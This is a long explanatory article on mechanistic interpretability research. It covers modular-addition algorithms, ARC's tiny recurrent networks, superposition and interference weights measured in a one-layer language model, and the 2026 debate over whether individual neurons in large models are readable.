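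The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, just inside the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies directly opposite, at 45 degrees. All pairs with the sum 3 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line, so the lines cut the disc like a pizza. To find the right line, the network must treat opposite points alike, which it can do by taking absolute values. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then converts the midpoint's angle into the angle of the sum without multiplying the inputs.

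The method has a blind spot. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The Pizza score therefore contains an extra factor that shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides:

```
|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)
```

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping a single circle in the embedding. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. So a formula can explain three quarters of the variance and still miss a systematic part of the computation. The network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle works on some inputs where the others fail.

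Making the attention more flexible moved networks from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm, but many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that formed clean circles. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded a network of each kind from Zhong's group and applied PCA to the values that enter the neurons of one frequency. In both networks, two components explained over 99% of the variance and the points filled a disc, as expected from the Pizza. The Clock would have placed the points only on the rim. They conclude that the Clock does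 not arise naturally in practice.

McCracken and colleagues go further and describe all these networks as versions of one abstract algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group. The researchers agree about the frequencies and the waves, but disagree about how the network gets from two angles to the angle of the sum, which is close to the step that Nanda and colleagues left unexplained. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on how similar that step must be for them to count as the same.

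### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC's AlgZoo collection suggests that networks with only a few hundred weights can be hard to understand, even though researchers have got this far with over 200,000. The collection contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, in four families, each trained on a different simple task. ARC has spent longest on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

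These networks read one number x at a time and keep a short list h of activations, which they update by

```
new h = ReLU(W_hh × h + W_hi × x)
```

A last matrix turns the final list into a score for each position. With d neurons and n numbers, the network has d² + d + nd parameters. That is 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers.

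ARC's hand-built version of the smallest network is easy to follow. Its two neurons update as

```
new h₁ = ReLU(x − h₁ + h₂)
new h₂ = ReLU(−x + h₁ − h₂)
```

For the sequence 5, 2, the values (h₁, h₂) go from (0, 0) to (5, 0) and then to (0, 3). The score for the second position is h₂ − h₁, here 3, and the score for the first is −3, so the network correctly picks the 2. It gets these scores by subtracting one number from the other. The trained network's weights have the same signs but less regular sizes, so ARC had to check each region of inputs in which the network behaves linearly. Of the 40 bits in this explanation, 22 come from showing that two pairs of coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,000.

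The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so checking every region is impractical for longer sequences. For the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work.

In the 432-parameter network, some of the mechanism is just as tidy. One neuron stores the largest number up to the previous step, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds it:

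```
new m = m + r
new r = ReLU(x − m − r)
```

For the sequence 3, 1, 5, the pair (m, r) goes through (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 2), and m + r is always the largest number so far. Three more neurons build on these two, for example by tracking the largest number with one recent entry left out. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in its hand-built network. The small errors in the approximations also add up. One outside researcher who worked on the puzzle found that removing almost any neuron greatly lowered the accuracy.

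ARC also uses an easier test than counting bits. It estimates a network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, then checks whether random sampling with the same amount of computation gives a closer estimate. For the smallest network, a handful of operations gave as good an estimate as tens of thousands of samples. For the 32-parameter network, the estimate was about as good as sampling. ARC would consider even matching sampling on the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough.

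The test has a practical purpose because ARC eventually wants to know whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation, which trying many inputs might never reveal. For now, ARC has turned to networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes methods that estimate a wide network's average output more accurately than sampling, without running the network. These methods break down as the number of layers grows, and in 2026 ARC announced a contest to improve on them, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

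The comparison with modular addition is not quite fair, because ARC requires more. Nanda and colleagues could measure their network's loss by running it on every pair of numbers, and did not have to deduce it from the weights. Many researchers would consider a 99% accurate hand-built network impressive evidence, but ARC does not accept it as an explanation of the trained network.

Still, the different standards are only part of the explanation. Most of the adding network's 512 neurons fall into five groups. The neurons in each group do much the same thing at the same frequency, so a few lines of trigonometry describe hundreds of them. ARC's 16 neurons have no known formula of that kind. ARC's hand-built solution uses 22 neurons, six more than the trained network, so the trained network may have too few to represent each quantity with a separate neuron. If so, its small size is part of the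 reason it is hard to read.

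## A tiny language model whose features share too little space

If ARC's 432-parameter network is hard to read because it has too few neurons, language models may have the same problem on a much larger scale. According to the superposition hypothesis, they represent far more properties of a text, called features, than they have dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. The overlap affects the weights between features as well as the features themselves.

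### Three features in a plane

Two features fit into a plane without disturbing each other, because their directions can be perpendicular. If a third is equally important, the best arrangement is to point all three 120 degrees apart:

```
f₁ = (1, 0)     f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)     f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

To read a feature, the network computes a weighted sum of its two activations, using the feature's direction as the weights. When only f₁ is active, the activations are (1, 0), and reading f₁ gives 1. Reading f₂ or f₃ gives −½, although neither is present, because the dot product of any two of these directions is −½. A ReLU sets both false signals to zero, correctly leaving only f₁.

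When f₁ and f₂ are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the three readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network recovers the right two features, but at half strength. When all three are active, their directions add up to zero, so all three readings are 0.

The arrangement is therefore tolerable if the features are rarely active together. Suppose each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. When f₁ is active, there is only about a 2% chance that another feature disturbs it. If each were active on half the inputs, the chance would be 75%.

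Positive false signals are harder to remove. When five features are spaced 72 degrees apart, each has a dot product of 0.31 with its neighbours, which a ReLU lets through because it is positive. A bias of −0.31 removes these signals but also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69, so the feature vectors must be longer to compensate.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. When a network had to fit five often-active features of varying importance into two dimensions, it kept only the two most important, much as PCA would. When the features were active less often, networks stored extra ones, at first in pairs of opposite directions and then in other shapes. Five equally important features formed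 a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never reduced the network's error.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reported that real language models have strongly overlapping features and agree quantitatively with a similar toy model, in which the loss is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that, in the original toy model, narrow networks leave some features almost unrepresented even when all are equally important, while wide networks give every feature a direction. Some researchers doubt that superposition makes individual neurons as hard to interpret as this account implies.

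### Learning a larger set of features

Nobody can look up the feature directions of a real language model, so researchers estimate them from its activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network with two matrices:

```
features            = ReLU(E × activations + bias)
rebuilt activations = D × features + bias
```

There are many more features than activations. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the features, so only a few features are active on any one input. Each row of the encoder E is the direction used to detect one feature, and the matching column of the decoder D is the direction that feature adds to the rebuilt activations. A person or another model then names the feature by examining the texts that activate it most.

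A sparse autoencoder finds features at one point in the network. It doesn't show how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it, because the effect passes through many neurons, and which neurons are active depends on the text. A transcoder solves this. It has two matrices, like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so a researcher can put it in the MLP's place.

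Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They inspected 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's, so the transcoder's features were about as easy to read.

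### From features to virtual weights

With a transcoder in place, the connection between two features in different layers is easy to calculate. When the earlier feature has activation a, it adds a times its decoder direction d to the residual stream. The later feature multiplies the stream by its encoder direction e. Because the stream is a sum, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one is

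```
a × (d · e)
```

Only a depends on the text, so the dot product d · e, the virtual weight between the two features, is the same in every context. Multiplying a whole encoder matrix by a whole decoder matrix gives all the virtual weights at once. A token can also take the place of one of the features. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder direction of a feature in a small GPT-2 model by the embedding of every token. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish surnames.

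For the three features in a plane, if each feature is read along the same direction it is written in, the virtual weights are

```
 1     −0.5   −0.5
−0.5    1     −0.5
−0.5   −0.5    1
```

The network's task is to copy each feature to itself, which requires only the three diagonal entries. The other six are nonzero because three perpendicular directions don't fit in a plane. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reinterpreted the 2022 experiment this way and called such entries interference weights, meaning virtual weights that are useless or harmful and exist only because the features share too little space.

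Large models probably have many of them. A table of virtual weights connecting 4,096 features to 4,096 others has about 16.8 million entries. If the connection runs through a residual stream of 256 numbers, the two matrices that produce the table have a total of only 2.1 million entries. Training therefore cannot set each virtual weight separately, and an adjustment that improves one also changes many others.

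Olah and colleagues first trained two toy networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights of one did not predict those of the other. They then built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and outputs that depended on several inputs. Some interference weights in this case were as large as useful ones, so an analyst could not tell them apart by size.

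Olah and colleagues considered two definitions. One compares each virtual weight with the weight the network would have if it had enough room. The other removes the weight and checks whether the loss rises. Both take too much computation to apply to every virtual weight in a large model. They described their note as very preliminary and asked readers to treat it like a few minutes of remarks at a lab meeting.

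Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, repeated the harder experiment but held the matrix that compresses the inputs fixed. They objected that removing weights one at a time doesn't show the effect of removing several together. Their method instead learns through training the order in which to keep weights. Keeping only the best-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the intact network had, so some interference weights raise the loss, at least in this toy model.

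Evidence from larger models is less direct. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculated the virtual weights of 1,000 features in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They then checked which connected features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest one in a million weights, a significant proportion of the positive ones connected features that were never active together. Such a weight probably has no effect, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues called this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because 150 million tokens may not include the rare texts on which a weight matters. A large negative weight can also be useful because it prevents two features from being active together.

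### A one-layer model, expanded a hundredfold

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson identified individual interference weights in a transformer trained on ordinary text. They cite the unused weights as earlier evidence and say these were found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, but the appendix they refer to reports the measurement for the 18-layer model.

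Their own model has a single layer and 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream is 256 numbers long, and it has four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model's loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that comes next. The model isn't good at predicting text, but it learned a lot. Its loss on new text is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly.

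Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added back the transcoder's errors, so the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original. They also left out the rescaling steps that most transformers apply between layers. Every path between two nonlinearities is then a fixed product of matrices, and there are six families of virtual weights:

| From | To | Approximate number |
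|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Scores for the next token | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions, through attention | Scores for the next token | 84 million |
| Features | Scores for the next token | 17 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions, through attention | Features | 84 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | Attention between them | 105 million |

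The total is about 331 million, over a hundred times the number of parameters in the original model.

One example comes from a scientific title in capitals that contains the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". But all three paths give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

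The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any next-token score is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

This weight connects pieces of words that anyone can read, with no learned features that the researchers might have misidentified. Yet it does not represent a fact the model had learned. Finding readable features is therefore not enough to make the weights between them readable.

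### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two things about a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to the score of a single token, they estimate it as

```
effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [ s² p (1 − p) ]
```

where s is the activation at the start of the connection and p is the probability the model gives to the token. Take two weights, both with s = 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.5. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008. The larger weight hardly matters, because the other paths have already made its token very unlikely. This is the case with "utions", whose weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

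Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight, which makes it a form of ablation. For the same kind of weight, the change in loss at one place in a text is

```
log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))  +  sw if the token is the right one
```

Suppose that s and w are 1 and p is 0.1. If the token is wrong, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.065. If it is right, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.935. A weight like this therefore reduces the average loss if its token is right more than about 6.5% of the time. Since "utions" is never the right token after "IN", its weight can only increase the loss.

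Most weights help in some places and hurt in others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether a weight helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues could calculate effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens, but they estimated helpfulness across the whole model only for random samples, using a billion tokens.

Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top of the list and put "T" first and "E" second. The other top tokens were also capitals that could plausibly follow "IN". But large weights aren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights already led to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and ranking them by effectiveness changed little.

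Ranking weights by effectiveness only partly worked for a feature that is active at the ends of words in French and other European languages. The feature's largest weights led to Arabic script. The ranking moved these down, but some of the most harmful weights stayed among the helpful ones.

A feature's largest input weights can also be misleading. One feature is strongly active on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two roughly cancel. An analyst who looked only at the largest weights might wrongly conclude that the feature detects position. The most effective inputs are the negative weights from spaces and similar tokens, along with the weight from the line break itself. Attention raises the feature's input in text that looks like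 code, and the negative weights keep it inactive on whitespace other than line breaks.

### What happened when the researchers removed weights

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average. Many of these averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. In total, the helpful weights in the sample lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it.

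In another sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness was not enough to tell them apart. The pressure during training to correct a harmful weight is much stronger when the weight has a large effect on the output than when it barely changes it.

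Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The full model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of uniform guessing, and removing the 70% of weights ranked least effective lost only about 0.2% of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more. Unlike in Arora and colleagues' toy model, removing the least effective weights did not lower the loss, because it removed weak helpful weights along with weak harmful ones. Nobody has removed all the harmful weights, since finding them would require measuring how helpful every weight is.

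Even 50 million weights are far more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, close to the original number, the model performed much worse. They suspect that no other way of ranking the weights would do much better, because so many of the weights help a little.

How discouraging this is depends on how complete an explanation has to be. In the random sample, about 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the total help. In the whole model, that would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters, which might still be worthwhile if most of them were easy to understand. Getting 99% of the help would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million. These estimates also add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so Arora and colleagues' objection that weights can matter jointly applies to them.

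### Still too many weights to read

The expansion helps explain the model but not repair it, because a virtual weight is a product of matrices and can't be deleted from the original transformer without changing other virtual weights. Turner and colleagues add that several of the transcoder's features still respond to unrelated things, and that the four attention heads probably do too. They left the transcoder's errors out of the scoring.

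Their measures also take too much computation in large models. Ameisen and colleagues had used a substitute that takes less, multiplying each virtual weight by a statistic of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. In the 18-layer model, this made the connections of a feature for naming games much easier to interpret. It also ranked some extremely small weights highly, so the ranking depended heavily on which features occur together and not just on the weights.

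Another way to avoid interference is to study fewer features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 raised the scores of answers ending in 5. But this approach explains the model only on addition problems, whereas virtual weights are appealing because they apply to every text.

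Turner and colleagues think the most promising way to make the whole table sparser is to find a better basis. Tokens might be described by their language or part of speech, so that one rule about word endings could replace thousands of weights between individual tokens. They expect interference to remain a problem for methods that split the weights instead of the activations, since those parts also pass information through the residual stream. For modular addition, researchers could take the right basis from known mathematics, but no comparable theory exists for the text a language model learns from.

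## Neurons in image and language models that may be readable as they are

The neurons in each MLP form a basis that needs no theory of language, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If a person could name each neuron's job, nobody would need to train a transcoder or search for something better. Researchers studied neurons this way for years, but much of the field then stopped, partly because of two findings in an image classifier. One of the researchers behind those findings now thinks that he and his colleagues misread them.

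### A car made of windows and wheels

Researchers at Google built the image classifier InceptionV1 in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an article about its neurons. To find out what a neuron responds to, they collected the photographs that activate it most and generated artificial images that activate it even more. Then they examined its weights.

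InceptionV1 applies each neuron at every position in the image. A connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each position of the earlier neuron relative to the later one. One neuron in the middle of the network responds to cars. Its weights from an earlier neuron for windows are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, and its weights from a wheel neuron are the other way round. A simplified version with invented numbers looks like this:

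```
           windows   wheels
top           2        −1
bottom       −1         2
```

A window above a wheel gives the neuron an input of 2 + 2 = 4. Turning the picture upside down changes the input to −1 − 1 = −2, which a ReLU changes to zero. The weights show how the network assembles a car from its parts. They also let us predict that an overturned car should activate the neuron less, which we couldn't predict from the label "car" alone.

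Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it appears to have several unrelated functions.

The second finding was that the car neuron fed into a set of neurons in the next layer that otherwise responded to dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons. A later neuron with positive weights on that combination could then recover the car. They presented this as an example of superposition.

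If networks generally worked like this, labelling neurons would be nearly pointless, because a network could pair its features in many almost equally good ways, and which pairing it learned would be an accident of training.

### Another look at the dog neurons

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models. In October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which he rejects both interpretations. He reports that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons, and he now regards the connections as ordinary generalization. The car was also the only example of its kind in the 2020 article, and he knows of no other published example.

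He explains the other neuron by saying that cat faces and the fronts of cars share a V shape, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about the essay. This explanation is easy to test because other objects with the same V should also activate the neuron. We would have no reason to expect that if the cat and the car shared a neuron by accident.

The lack of any component that reads the stored feature is good evidence about this one circuit, because a feature that nothing reads can't affect the answer. It is weaker evidence about other networks. Neurons can also be unreadable without superposition. A network with two neurons has room for two features, but if the features point along axes turned 45 degrees from the neurons' own, each neuron responds to both features.

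Cammarata therefore also needed to show that the neurons are readable. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 was the worst case, with almost no easily interpretable neurons. He blames the architecture, which caused the later layers to overflow, and weak tools, which made the layer look even less coherent. Researchers have since found ways to help the deep layers of such networks learn. When he trained a version with such improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easily interpretable, as was most of the rest of the network.

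He had not changed the size of the network or the training data. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, a network of the same size should still have had them.

He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found them broadly legible at every size. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. Real photographs contain many broad categories like "car" that a network with few neurons can represent in this way. The toy networks that made superposition famous behaved differently, but in most of them the artificial features were independent of one another, so there were no broader categories to represent.

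All of these results depend on people's judgment that they can tell what a neuron responds to, and a network may pass that test while people miss part of its computation. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic changed the nonlinearity in some language models, and the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%. They warned that the change might have hidden other features or made them harder to find.

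### Neurons that branch out

Cammarata finds neurons that respond to more than one pattern even in networks he considers clean. He attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect one pattern during training, then others that develop from it, and so on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

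The combination makes sense once the middle step is visible, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they were also expanding to cover neighbouring concepts.

This idea is risky because a determined person can find a link between almost any two things. GPT-3, for example, generated themes for meaningless lists of words from GPT-2's matrices. Watching a neuron during training gives some protection, because the link has to appear at the right time. Predicting the next offshoot before it appeared would be stronger evidence.

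### Two poles for each neuron

For language models, Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons. The gated layers of most current models compute each neuron's activation as

```
activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),   where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))
```

x is the list of inputs, and g and u are the neuron's rows in two weight matrices. If g · x is 2, SiLU turns it into 1.76. Multiplying that by u · x gives an activation of 5.28 when u · x is 3, and −5.28 when u · x is −3. If g · x is −2, SiLU gives only −0.24, and the activation is small for both values of u · x. So g · x mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and u · x determines the sign.

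A neuron with a negative activation adds its output column to the residual stream with the sign reversed. The positive and negative signs of the activation are called the neuron's poles, and the two can respond to quite different texts.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately is reasonable, since later layers can respond differently to each sign. But it also makes it easier for units to qualify as readable, because a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, becomes two units with one function each.

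In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that:

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

He reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The results had looked hopeless three years earlier, in 2023. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron based on texts that activated it, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. The same year, Anthropic had a person score the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median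 neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

Tools have improved since then. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with eight billion parameters to write such labels and released a label for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, the labels were about as good as those of a human expert. A poor tool can also make a neuron seem harder to interpret than it is. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions. The tool had used only the text before each token, and in the puzzling cases the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

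The models also differ. Anthropic's one-layer model had only 512 neurons, and all of its MLP's computation had to go through them. Qwen3-32B has many layers, so its neurons can build on those in earlier layers. The experiments with InceptionV1 suggest that changing the architecture can matter a great deal even when the size stays the same.

It is harder to say how much of the change comes from the threshold. OpenAI's score required a description to predict numbers, whereas Cammarata's audits test whether the things that activate a pole belong together. Whether they do depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also depends on what counts as one thing, for example whether two similar idioms in different languages do. In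 smaller samples where he considered only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

He says the score is only a broad pointer, and that he put it back after early readers felt lost without one. To separate the three causes, someone would have to score GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B with the same tool and threshold. Without that comparison, the rise from 1.7% to 90% can't be taken as a measure of how much more readable the models have become.

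### What activates a neuron and what it does

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels from OpenAI's project as two different claims. The first is that the neuron activates on every text that refers to the concept and on no other text. The second is that the neuron carries the concept through the model, so that changing its activation changes how the model treats the concept. Even the most confident labels had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on the second.

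Conversely, a neuron can have a clear effect that its label misses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes "John" to the output in two unrelated cases, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The label that Choi and colleagues' method gives this neuron doesn't mention John. The texts that activate the neuron suggest that it combines hacking with the Bible, but its effect on the residual stream is simply to promote "John". It does this when its activation is negative, so reading the output column without reversing its sign would give the wrong answer.

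Shone and Dunlap examined outputs more widely and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used individual neurons to steer models about as well as methods that need training. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

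The most thorough tests are in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every token, the loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of what the experts' neurons do depends on their strong activations.

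For those strong activations, they traced which earlier neurons had caused each one and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar traces into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

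AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. A judge model that saw only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because an overly broad description can pass it. If a neuron responds to text about Colorado, the description "place names in the western United States" would still separate that text from most random text. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

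The researchers also used the descriptions to generate text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The descriptions were therefore useful for predicting responses to new inputs, which a summary of old examples might not have been. This goes some way towards a causal account of these neurons, although the descriptions still leave out part of each neuron's effect.

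### A hunch, or less than 0.01%

The first objections came before these results, and *Media Monitor* gives MIT Technology Review's account of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who had tested OpenAI's labels with Huang and colleagues, said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, found the essay interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

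Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. According to *Media Monitor*, he said the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The technical paper answers part of Potts's objection, because it replaces a general impression with ablations and predictions that others can repeat. It does much less to answer Hilton's. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Cammarata counts the poles for which someone can name a main function. ARC asks for an explanation of the whole network, which it could not give even for its 16-neuron one. By that standard, nobody has a full account of any large language model, however many of its neurons have been labeled. Hilton's point still stands, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure his percentage exactly.

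The number of neurons involved is also a difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the research group inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's ablation on 23 open models. They allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model still needed on each token, rather than fixing the number of neurons.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
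| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In larger models, a smaller share of the neurons is enough to account for a prediction to this accuracy. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rises about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an analyst would have to combine 286,000 of them to account for one prediction of the largest Gemma model to the same accuracy.

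inneratom-ai also question how typical Goodfire's figure is. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. If it is included in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. The router may also make the other experts' neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert a narrow range of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. They have also announced a test of the 90% estimate, which their ablations do not address.

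### The weights between readable neurons

In InceptionV1, weights connect the neurons of one layer almost directly to those of the next, so labeling the neurons also makes the weights between them readable. In a transformer, the residual stream lies between the neurons of different layers. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition, where features overlap, in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, that correcting the errors would probably not be worth it, and that compression is needed much more in the stream.

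If she is right, Cammarata's neurons are compatible with the interference weights in Turner and colleagues' tiny model, because each neuron may have a sensible function even though many of the weights between neurons are useless.

The "John" neuron shows how large the problem is. It is in layer 28, and roughly 400,000 neurons in earlier layers write into the same residual stream, which is 4,096 numbers long. To find out from the weights why the neuron becomes active, one would multiply its two input rows by the output columns of all those earlier neurons, which gives about 800,000 virtual weights. Many of these are likely to be interference, and the label "adds John" does not help identify which ones.

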